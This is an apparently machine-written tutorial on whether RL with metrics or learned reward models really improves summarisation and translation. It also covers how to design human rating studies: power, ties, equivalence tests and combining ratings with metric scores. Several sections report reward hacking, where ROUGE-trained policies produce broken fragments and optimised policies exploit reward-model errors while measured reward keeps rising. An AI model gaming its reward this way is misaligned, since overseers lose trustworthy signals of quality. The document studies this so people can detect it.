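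For a property that a text either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between texts with and without it, where $p$ is the share of texts with the property. Suppose 10% of the SFT summaries end in a broken sentence, and the reward model scores them 0.3 points higher on average than the rest. With β = 0.5, the share grows by about $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 / 0.5$, or 5.4 percentage points. If only 0.1% of summaries had the fault, the same bias would add just 0.06 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues similarly observe that a moderate bias in the reward hardly changes how often a model is sycophantic if the base model almost never is.

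A verifier that returns only pass or fail leads to an even simpler result. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative odds, as *Wrong the Same Way* proves for the ideal optimum, so the mix of texts among those that pass stays the same. Any other property can then change only through the pass rate:

$$\text{change in } g = (\text{change in pass rate}) \times (\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}).$$

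If the share of an article's summaries that pass the verifier rises from 70% to 95%, and passing summaries average 1.2 ROUGE points more than failing ones, the average ROUGE score rises by only 0.3 points. A verifier that checks facts could therefore remove most factual errors and barely change ROUGE.

### When the metric rose and readers were not impressed

Google's researchers ran into this problem in 2016 while building a neural translation system for Google Translate. After ordinary training, they continued with RL, scoring each sentence by the smaller of its n-gram precision and recall, a measure similar to BLEU. They combined this reward with the usual likelihood objective. Raters then scored 500 English–French examples from 0 to 6, comparing the systems' translations side by side. Both neural systems in the table are ensembles of eight models.

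| System | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the ratings did not improve. They had room to improve, since human translations scored 0.36 points higher than the system did before RL.

The researchers suggested that the rating study may have been too small, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. They doubted the results enough to leave RL out of their experiments on production data.

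The spread of the ratings was not published, but a rough calculation helps weigh the first two explanations. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for RL's effect would run from about −0.11 to +0.07. Switching from the phrase-based to the neural system raised ratings by 0.59 points and BLEU by 3.35. At that rate, RL's gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised ratings by 0.14 points, which is outside the interval, so sample size may not be the whole explanation. However, that rate comes from switching to a completely different kind of system and may be too high for a small refinement.

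Tuning the decoder (the part that searches for the best output) produced some of the same improvement as RL and took less compute. The researchers tuned it to stop favouring short translations and to cover the whole source sentence. On their development data, RL raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with an untuned decoder, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 when each model used its best decoder settings. Better decoding could therefore also supply more than half of RL's apparent gain.

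#### Readable and unreadable summaries

A year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger conflict between ROUGE scores and readers' ratings. They trained a news summariser on reference summaries, then continued training one copy with ROUGE-L as the only reward and another with a mixed objective. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The crowdworkers did not know which model had written each summary.

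| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model that Paulus and colleagues trained only to maximize ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Many ended in short, broken sentences. One summary of an article about a motor race included the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has." and "To lead 2,000 laps." but scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. A fragment can raise ROUGE-L if its words match the reference summary, because ROUGE-L does not measure whether the words form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, as the reward, the summaries almost always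 reached the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

The mixed objective combines the RL loss with the usual loss for predicting the reference summary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

The two losses are on very different scales, so the likelihood term can matter even with a weight of 0.0016. It penalizes broken sentences because reference summaries rarely contain them. The RL loss had no KL penalty, and the likelihood term did a similar job. The readability gain of 0.28 points over the supervised model has no confidence interval, so it is much less certain than the 2.58-point drop from training on ROUGE alone.

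*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom et al., 2019) later used these ratings to test metrics. ROUGE-L correlated only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. A metric based on how confidently a question-answering model could use the summary to answer questions about the article did better, at 0.33 and 0.31. The ROUGE correlations are probably lower than they would be for summarisers not optimised for ROUGE, because a third of the systems in the data had been trained on ROUGE alone. Still, training with question-answering rewards produced better summaries than training with ROUGE rewards, according to both human ratings and automatic metrics.

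### When readers saw an improvement that the metric missed

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm et al., 2019) trained a reward model on crowdworkers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The model needs only the article and the summary, not a reference summary. Across individual summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

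They then took an existing summariser that selects sentences from an article and rewrites them, and trained two versions of its sentence selector, one with each reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
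| Learned reward | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

The model trained on the learned reward scored 1.7 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the model trained on ROUGE, but its summaries were rated 0.45 points higher (p = 0.0057). Repetition partly explains the difference, since six of the ROUGE-trained model's 20 summaries repeated information, compared with two of the other model's. Although 20 articles is a small sample, the result is hard to attribute to chance because the learned-reward model did better on 15 articles and worse on only 3.

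In a second test, five people rated three extractive summarisers, which copy whole sentences from the article. The readers' ranking was the reverse of the ranking by ROUGE-1. The system with the highest ROUGE score also wrote the longest summaries, averaging 94.5 tokens compared with 83.4 and 85.6 for the other two. Böhm and colleagues cite other research that found longer summaries get higher ROUGE scores in this length range.

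The abstractive experiment is a good example of the plain-metric control, since the two runs differ mainly in their reward. But it doesn't show how much the reward model improved on the same system without RL, because raters never saw that system's summaries. If training on ROUGE made the summaries worse, some of the learned reward's advantage would come from doing less harm.

These early studies cover three of the four outcomes.

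| | Readers noticed an improvement | Readers noticed no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric rose | The mixed objective of Paulus and colleagues | Google's English–French system; ROUGE-only training by Paulus and colleagues, where readers saw a clear decline |
| Metric stayed flat or fell | The learned reward of Böhm and colleagues, compared with a ROUGE reward | Possibly Google's English–German model: RL changed BLEU from 24.67 to 24.60, but the researchers reported no ratings |

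#### A metric can stop working as the model improves

A metric that ranks a base model's outputs reasonably well may be useless for ranking a trained policy's outputs. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their supervised models, labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, which is chance. The reward model's ranking still matched the labellers' choice on 62% of those pairs. Another common measure, the probability that the supervised model assigns to a summary, did no better than chance.

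One likely reason is that summaries from a weaker model differ in obvious ways, such as whether they mention the main event, and word overlap can partly detect those differences. Once training has removed most of the obvious faults, ROUGE may not measure the differences that remain. The team should therefore check how well ROUGE agrees with readers on the trained policy's own summaries, even if ROUGE agreed well with readers on the SFT model's summaries.

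Readers can also prefer a model's outputs for a property that the developers did not mean to improve, such as length. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the feedback-trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and length explained about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. After the researchers adjusted for length, labellers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human references about 65% of the time.

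### Too much optimisation

The covariance formula describes a small update. With a weak KL penalty, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ grows so quickly that a few very high-scoring texts can dominate, even if they were extremely rare before training. Shapira and colleagues point out that a change can therefore reverse direction as optimisation gets stronger.

Suppose the SFT model writes three kinds of summary. Ordinary summaries (69.9%) have a quality of 4 and a reward of 0, and good ones (30%) have a quality of 6 and a reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% exploit an error in the reward model and get a reward of 3, although their quality is 1. The table gives the ideal policy for each β.

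| β | Good summaries | Exploiting summaries | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 12% | 1.03 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 91% | 2.81 | 1.5 |

At first the reward and quality rise together, because the reward correctly separates good summaries from ordinary ones. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the reward nearly doubles but quality stays flat. Below β = 0.5, almost all of the extra reward comes from the error. The average reward rises throughout, so a training curve that plots only the reward doesn't reveal the problem. A small sample may not reveal it either, because the chance that 16 SFT summaries of one article include one that exploits the error is only 1.6%.

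Stiennon and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, its scores correlated negatively with the labellers' preferences.

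A team can look for overoptimization by saving several versions of the policy at increasing KL divergence and having people rate a small sample of outputs from each. If an earlier version gets better ratings than the final one, the reward model was useful but training went on too long. Comparing only the final policy with the SFT model would miss this.

### Metrics that share the reward's errors

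The covariance formula also gives the size of the bias when a metric shares the reward's errors. Suppose the reward is $r = q + e$ and the metric is $m = q + e'$, where $q$ is true quality and the two errors are unrelated to it. Then

$$\frac{\text{change in metric}}{\text{change in quality}} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(e, e')}{\text{Var}(q)}.$$

If $q$, $e$ and $e'$ all have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the metric and quality rise by the same amount. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the metric rises 1.5 points for every point of quality, while the reward itself rises 2. A metric that shares some of the reward's errors therefore still overstates the improvement, but by less than the reward does. If the policy gained reward purely by exploiting shared errors, the metric would rise with no improvement in quality.

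Gehrmann recommends that researchers use the same methods to build reward models and metrics but keep the two separate, because under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model of human preferences may be accurate on common texts but wrong on unusual ones, and optimisation pushes a policy towards the unusual ones. Gehrmann also warns against relying on a few shared benchmarks, since developers would then optimise for whatever those benchmarks reward.

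One of Gehrmann's experiments suggests that large language models used as judges share many errors. Several models judged whether the content of a summary was attributable to its article. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, although no prompted model matched the human labels on more than 74% of the summaries. Two judges of that accuracy with independent errors would agree only about 60% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features. Human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of the shared errors are probably mistakes in the labels, which make both models appear wrong when they are right.

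Pombal and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a language model, Prometheus 2, as a judge to select among Chinese–English translations. Prometheus 2 gave the selected translations an average score of 4.06, up from 3.54 for ordinary decoding. A second judge, InstructScore, also scored them slightly higher, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Without human ratings of these translations, we cannot tell from the scores which metrics were right.

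The summarisation team could add a language model as a judge. It would detect the paraphrases and broken sentences that ROUGE misses, but it was probably trained on preferences similar to the reward model's, including a bias towards longer answers. If the judge rates the new summaries higher and ROUGE is flat, the summaries may be better, or the judge and the reward model may share a bias. The team could rule out a length bias by comparing summaries of equal length, but it would need readers to rule out biases that nobody has thought of.

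### Translation models trained on learned metrics

Recent translation systems are a better test than the early studies because their developers train on learned metrics that agree with human judgments far more often than BLEU does. One encouraging example is Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a reference-free translation metric in place of human preferences. It was published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, and its developers found improvements in both human evaluation and automatic metrics.

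The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) includes both metric scores and human ratings, so the two can be compared directly. Google's translation team fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general language model, with SFT and then RL. The RL rewards included MetricX (which estimates translation errors), a model that marks individual errors, chrF, and a judge of whether the text sounds native. MetricX improved for all 55 language pairs the team tested. Professional translators then marked errors in translations for ten pairs, and the team converted these marks into a score.

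The table covers the seven pairs that have both kinds of results. Lower scores are better. "27B" and "12B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| English into | MetricX: Gemma 27B | MetricX: trained 27B | MetricX: trained 12B | People: Gemma 27B | People: trained 27B | People: trained 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| German | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
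| Marathi | 4.11 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Korean | 3.43 | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.36 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.07 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Serbian | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |

When the two models are the same size, MetricX and the translators mostly agree. The translators found fewer errors after training in six of the seven pairs. The exception is German, where MetricX fell by 27%, one of the largest relative improvements in the table, but the translators did not find fewer errors.

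On MetricX, the trained 12B model beats the larger, untrained Gemma 27B in all seven language pairs. Translators rated it better in two, equal in one and worse in four, with by far the largest gap in Serbian. We would expect this pattern if training on MetricX had inflated the model's MetricX scores. However, the metric scores come from a 2024 test set and the human ratings from a 2025 one. If the newer texts were harder, they may have exposed weaknesses in the smaller model that the older ones did not.

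Of the other three language pairs the translators rated, Czech–Ukrainian improved, Czech–German stayed about level and Japanese–English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4. The team traced the Japanese–English decline to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. A single average can hide an increase in one kind of error and a decrease in others, so raters should record the type of each error as well as an overall score.

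These ratings are good evidence that the full training procedure helped readers in most languages, but they do not isolate the effect of the rewards. The baseline is Gemma 3 before SFT, and the SFT data included translations that MetricX had selected from 128 candidates each. To measure how much RL added, the translators would also have had to rate the model after SFT but before RL.

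## Settling the matter with human ratings

To find out what its reward model added, the summarisation team should have people compare the SFT summariser with the policy trained from it using RL. Both should summarise the same articles, each at its best decoding settings. If resources allow, the team should add a third arm, the SFT summariser trained further on the preferred summaries.

### What raters see and answer

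A rater can choose the better of two summaries or score each one on a scale. Choosing works well when the summaries are similar, because small differences are easier to see side by side than to express as a 5 or a 6. The results show how often the new summary wins but not by how much. Choosing is usually enough for two arms, but a scale is more practical for several because the number of pairs grows quickly, with four arms making six pairs. A scale also lets the team include human-written summaries and see how much room for improvement remains.

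Some raters give higher scores than others on a rating scale. If each rater scores both summaries of an article, subtracting one score from the other cancels this difference, just as the paired bootstrap cancels differences between articles. Pairing by article can also save a lot of work. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used six sets of human ratings of translations to calculate that rating two systems on different sentences instead of the same ones would raise the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

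When different people have to rate different systems, they can all also score one shared set of texts. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on the translation model NLLB-200, describes this method. If one group scores the shared set 0.3 points above the average of all groups, one possible correction is to subtract 0.3 from that group's other scores.

Fluency, coherence and overall quality need separate questions, since a reward model may improve one and damage another. *No Language Left Behind* used a rating scale that gives meaning far more weight than fluency. This suits languages whose translations are still often wrong, but it could miss the improvement from a reward module that only made the text read better. The summarisation team can ask about fluency and coherence before showing the article, because neither depends on whether the summary is accurate. It should also name one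 main question in advance, because with three independent questions, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

Raters should not know which model wrote which summary, and a computer should randomize the order within each pair. Someone who expects the new model to be better can find reasons to prefer it. Repeated patterns, such as a fixed opening phrase, can also reveal which model wrote a summary, so it helps if each person rates only a small share of the pairs. Showing a few pairs twice, with the order reversed, will reveal raters who simply pick the summary on the left.

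Raters should also be allowed to call a tie. Otherwise, raters with no preference guess, and their guesses pull the result towards 50%. The usual test ignores ties, so the team should report how many there were. Suppose raters prefer the new summary in 60% of untied pairs. With 10% ties, it wins 54% of all pairs and loses 36%, a net preference of 18 points. With 80% ties, it wins 12% and loses 8%, and the net preference falls to 4 points.

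Length alone can determine which summary raters prefer. The simplest precaution is to give both models the same target length. If the policy still writes longer summaries, the team should record the length of every summary to estimate which model raters would prefer at equal length.

### Who rates, and which ratings count

Crowdworkers cost less than experts but may miss errors that experts catch. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that crowd ratings of translations correlated poorly with a detailed error analysis by experts, and that some automatic metrics did better than the crowd. The case for crowdworkers is stronger when the task needs no special skill. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) notes that crowdworkers are convenient for judging text in a single language, and cites evidence that quality control makes their ratings more consistent.

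Native speakers should rate fluency, as they did for the Norwegian chat model of Samuel and colleagues. The best raters of overall quality are people who would use the summaries, if they have time to read the articles.

Some crowdworkers click through the task without reading. *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment* (2017) cites reports that between 38% and 57% of crowd submissions were of low quality, even when the organisers were rejecting dubious work. Mixing in obviously worse texts can catch careless raters. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) did this with deliberately damaged translations. The summarisation team could replace one sentence of a summary with a sentence about a different event and check that raters prefer the intact version.

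The team has to write down the exclusion rule before it sees the results, for example that it will discard anyone who fails more than two of ten such checks. When so many ratings are doubtful, the winner can depend on which reasonable rule the team uses, and it's tempting to choose the one that favours the new model. The team also has to set the number of ratings in advance. If it keeps collecting votes until the difference is significant at the 5% level, it will find a significant difference far more often than 5% of the time when none exists.

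### More articles or more raters

A team that can pay for 600 ratings could spread them over 600 articles or collect three on each of 200. Suppose raters score both summaries of an article on a 7-point scale, and one "rating" is the difference between the two scores. If $R$ raters share the work evenly, with $n$ articles and $k$ ratings per article, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

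$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}}.$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is how much the true difference varies between articles, $\sigma_r$ is how much raters differ in their average preference for one system over the other, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining noise in a single rating. A study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The table uses $\sigma_a$ = 0.8, $\sigma_r$ = 0.3 and $\sigma_e$ = 1.2.

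| 600 ratings | Standard error | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 articles, 3 ratings each, 3 raters | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 600 articles, 1 rating each, 3 raters | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 200 articles, 3 ratings each, 30 raters | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 600 articles, 1 rating each, 30 raters | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Adding articles helps a little, but adding raters helps much more. With only three raters, no number of articles would bring the last column below about 0.48. In the earlier example, a good reward model raised readers' ratings by 0.32 points. Thirty raters could detect that difference with 600 ratings, but three could not detect it reliably.

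These figures depend on the assumed spreads, and the published advice also varies. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated a related task, comparing how well two models match human judgments. Adding items worked better than adding ratings per item when the measure was the number of wins, but adding ratings per item worked better when it was the average size of the error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that studies need larger budgets once the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. In one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

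*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that disagreement between raters is not always error. Readers may like different summaries, in which case even a careful rater can't represent them all. For a two-way preference test, a sensible plan is to collect one vote per article on most articles, spread across a large group of raters, and several votes per article on perhaps 50 others to measure how much people disagree.

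### How many comparisons a study needs

If readers have no preference, untied votes should split about evenly. A binomial test measures how surprising the actual split would be in that case. If the true share of readers who prefer the new summary is $p$, the number of untied pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With a true preference of 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 pairs.

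| True preference | Untied pairs needed | Total pairs if 30% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,119 |
| 60% | 194 | 278 |
| 65% | 85 | 122 |
| 70% | 47 | 68 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The formula also assumes that votes are independent, so ten votes on one article, or 200 votes from one person, provide less information than the same number of independent votes.

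Most published studies are smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) collected 117 comparisons on rating scales from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. Three ratings per item was most common, but the number was not reported for 34% of the experiments.

Card and colleagues then estimated how much raters and items vary in several large datasets, and used those estimates to simulate studies. With three raters and 100 items, a study usually had too little power unless the two systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a 7-point scale. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, required at least ten ratings on each of 100 items. They recommend using more raters per item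 as well as more items. This is compatible with spreading a fixed number of ratings over more articles, because extra raters in their simulations increase the total number of ratings.

A team can run the same kind of simulation for its own design. It first assumes an effect, which should be the smallest one that would change its decision. It then generates artificial ratings with realistic variation between raters and articles, applies the planned test, and repeats this a few thousand times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect.

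For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split reference summaries of news articles into short facts and had crowdworkers check which facts appeared in the output of 12 summarisers. For pairs of systems 1 to 2 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, a study with 100 articles had about 20% power, and one with 500 had about 50%. They put the usual sample in recent summarisation research at 50 to 100 articles, which gave 80% power only when systems were more than 5 points apart. A gain of 0.3 ROUGE points is far smaller than these differences. However, checking facts measures only content, and the summarisation team's readers might notice an improvement in the writing.

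Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A sample of 25 people has about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. The result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) choose the better system, so every significant result from a sample this size overstates the true preference.

### A translation study with 50 sentences per language

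Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, compared people's preferences with a metric before and after RL. They started with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which had already learned to translate by training on pairs of translated sentences, and trained it further with GRPO, separately for each of 13 target languages.

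The reward was the average of two learned scores, neither of which needs a reference translation. LaBSE converts the source sentence and its translation into vectors and measures how similar they are. COMET-Kiwi predicts how professional translators would rate the translation. Training made three passes over about 1,000 English sentences, with 12 sampled translations for each. The average chrF++ score rose in every language, by as little as 0.08 points for Arabic and as much as 3.94 for Traditional Chinese.

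They then chose four languages and 50 test sentences for each. One bilingual rater per language saw each source sentence with both translations in random order, without knowing which system produced each, and chose the better translation or called a tie. A few Bengali and Polish votes were missing. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

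| Language | chrF++ gain | Preferred RL | Preferred base model | Ties | RL's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 34 | 4 | 12 | 89% (76% to 96%) |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 39% (22% to 59%) |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 21 | 21 | 8 | 50% (36% to 64%) |
| Polish | +0.41 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 46% (30% to 62%) |

The Chinese rater clearly preferred the RL policy. NLLB-200's known defect of mixing Traditional and Simplified characters may explain part of this preference. If RL made the model use the right script more consistently, a reader would notice at once.

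Garcia-Estrada and colleagues interpret the four results as evidence of a threshold above which people notice metric gains. But the three smaller studies, which used a one-sided test at the 5% level, would probably have missed a modest preference. In the Turkish study, which had 42 untied pairs, the RL policy needed at least 27 votes for a significant result. If readers truly preferred it 60% of the time, it would get that many votes only 34% of the time. With the same true preference, the chance of a significant result was 31% for Polish and 24% for Bengali. Even the Turkish study had 80% power only for true preferences of about 69% or more.

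These three results don't show a gain, but they don't show that the two systems are equally good either. Each interval includes a preference of nearly 60% for the RL policy and an equally strong or stronger preference for the base model. Across the three languages combined, the RL policy won 46 of 100 votes, with an interval from 37% to 56%. A large average gain across these languages is therefore unlikely, but a small gain or a substantial loss is still possible. The interval also doesn't account for differences in taste between the three raters. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues call the study underpowered and present it as a quick check.

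#### What size of chrF++ gain people notice

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say that people rarely notice gains below 2 chrF++ points, citing *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, 2015). That paper can't have tested this threshold, because Popović introduced chrF++ two years later.

*No Language Left Behind*, the original NLLB-200 report, gives a much lower figure, which is too optimistic. It concludes that people can often detect a gain of 0.5 chrF++ and almost always a gain of 1. Raters scored 506 sentences per translation direction for a baseline and three improved models. In 37 cases, an improved model gained more than 0.5 chrF++ in some direction, but human scores improved significantly in only 24 of these (65%), and the average gains in those 24 were 2.5 to 3 chrF++.

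Earlier system comparisons by Kocmi and colleagues fall in between. When one system led another by 1 point on chrF, the older version of the metric, the human ranking agreed about 70% of the time. When the lead was 2.12 points, it agreed about 85% of the time. Whether an improvement is noticeable depends partly on the size of the study, so there is probably no fixed threshold. A study with ten times as many sentences can detect a much smaller improvement.

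#### What the ratings leave out

The raters compared the RL policy only with the base model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also used SFT to train a model on human translations of the same sentences. After three passes, it gained more chrF++ than RL in all four rated languages, including 5.67 points against 5.07 in Chinese and 1.80 against 0.95 in Turkish. (The base model's scores in this comparison differ from those behind the table above, and the paper does not explain why.) Nobody rated the SFT translations, so it is unknown how much the reward adds over SFT, even for Chinese. But RL needed no translations for this training stage, so the base model may be the right comparison for a language that has none.

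The paper also argues that RL helps most where the base model is weakest. Traditional Chinese fits that pattern, but among the other 12 languages, those with higher base scores tended to gain more with the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter model (correlation +0.67). A low metric score alone is therefore not enough to show that RL would help much.

### Showing that two systems are equally good

To justify dropping the reward model, the team may want evidence that it makes no important difference. An equivalence test can provide this, because the team starts by assuming that an important difference exists and then tries to rule it out. An ordinary significance test can't, since a tiny study will almost always "find no difference".

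The team first decides which differences would be too small to matter. Suppose it would not maintain a reward model whose outputs raters preferred less than 55% of the time, and would not worry about a loss of the same size. The margin is then 45% to 55%. After collecting the votes, the team runs two one-sided tests, one against a true preference of 45% or lower and the other against 55% or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the systems are equivalent within the margin. The same check can be made by confirming that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

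For a margin of $\delta$ on either side of 50%, and systems that really are equal, 80% power requires about

$$n = \frac{0.25\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.14}{\delta^2}$$

untied pairs. That is 857 pairs for a margin of 5 percentage points and 215 for a margin of 10. The Turkish result was a perfect tie, 21 to 21, but its 90% interval runs from 38% to 62%, so it doesn't establish equivalence even within the wider margin.

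If the team only needs to know whether the gain is large enough to justify the reward model, it can drop the lower limit and test only against 55%. This takes about 620 untied pairs. If the test fails to rule out 55%, it remains unsettled whether the reward model is worth keeping.

Ties are useful if the team counts all pairs. Suppose 160 of 200 pairs are ties and the other 40 split evenly. Each model's share of the untied votes is very uncertain, but the 90% interval for the net preference over all 200 pairs is only about −5 to +5 points. That may be enough for a team deciding whether readers would notice if the reward model were removed.

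### Combining a few ratings with many metric scores

Several hundred human ratings may cost too much, while a metric can score thousands of summaries cheaply. In prediction-powered evaluation, the metric scores the summaries of all the articles, and people rate those of a random sample. Comparing the ratings with the metric's scores on that sample shows how far off the metric is.

Gao and colleagues developed this method for comparing translation systems. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average difference in human ratings between the two systems on the rated items. Let $\bar{m}_{\text{rated}}$ and $\bar{m}_{\text{unrated}}$ be the average differences in metric score on the rated items and on the rest. The estimate is

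$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{m}_{\text{rated}}).$$

Suppose people rate summaries of 200 articles, and the new model's summaries score 0.30 points higher on average. A language model judge scores the same summaries from 0 to 100 and puts the new model's 2.0 points ahead, but on 1,800 other articles it puts them only 1.2 points ahead. This suggests that the 200 rated articles happened to favour the new model, so the estimate should come down. With $\lambda$ = 0.09, it becomes 0.30 − 0.09 × 0.8, or about 0.23.

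The judge's general bias cancels out. If it scored every new summary 10 points too high, its averages on the rated articles and on the whole set would both rise by 10, and the difference between them would stay the same. This makes the method useful after RL, when a metric may share errors with the reward model. The rated articles have to be a random sample of the whole set.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human and metric differences, meaning how far the metric favours the new system most on the same articles as people do. If $L$ is the number of rated items and $U$ the number of unrated ones,

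$$\lambda = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}\cdot\frac{U}{L+U},$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and metric differences. In the example, these are 1.6 and 8, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The variance falls by a share of $\rho^2\,U/(L+U)$, here 22.5%. The 95% interval narrows from 0.30 ± 0.22 to 0.23 ± 0.20, as if people had rated about 258 articles instead of 200.

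When there are many more unrated items than rated ones, the fraction of human ratings saved is $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half of the ratings, but one of 0.3 would save only 9%. Most teams will therefore need fewer ratings, but still a study of roughly the same scale. A metric that served as the reward may save less, because a model that exploits the metric's errors probably weakens its correlation with readers' ratings.

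Gao and colleagues tested the method by resampling six sets of human-rated translations from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 rated items and 800 unrated ones. The combined estimates were consistently more precise than those from human ratings alone. But in their simulations, the standard test could produce too many false positives when few items were rated. For such cases they suggest a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences to see how large an average could arise by chance. Their method does not model disagreement between raters as a separate source of error.

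### When a model judge can replace people

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues built confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a judge based on a large language model, without any human ratings. The intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. More test items would not have helped, because they reduce random error but not the judge's bias. When they combined GEMBA's scores with human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference nearly 95% of the time.

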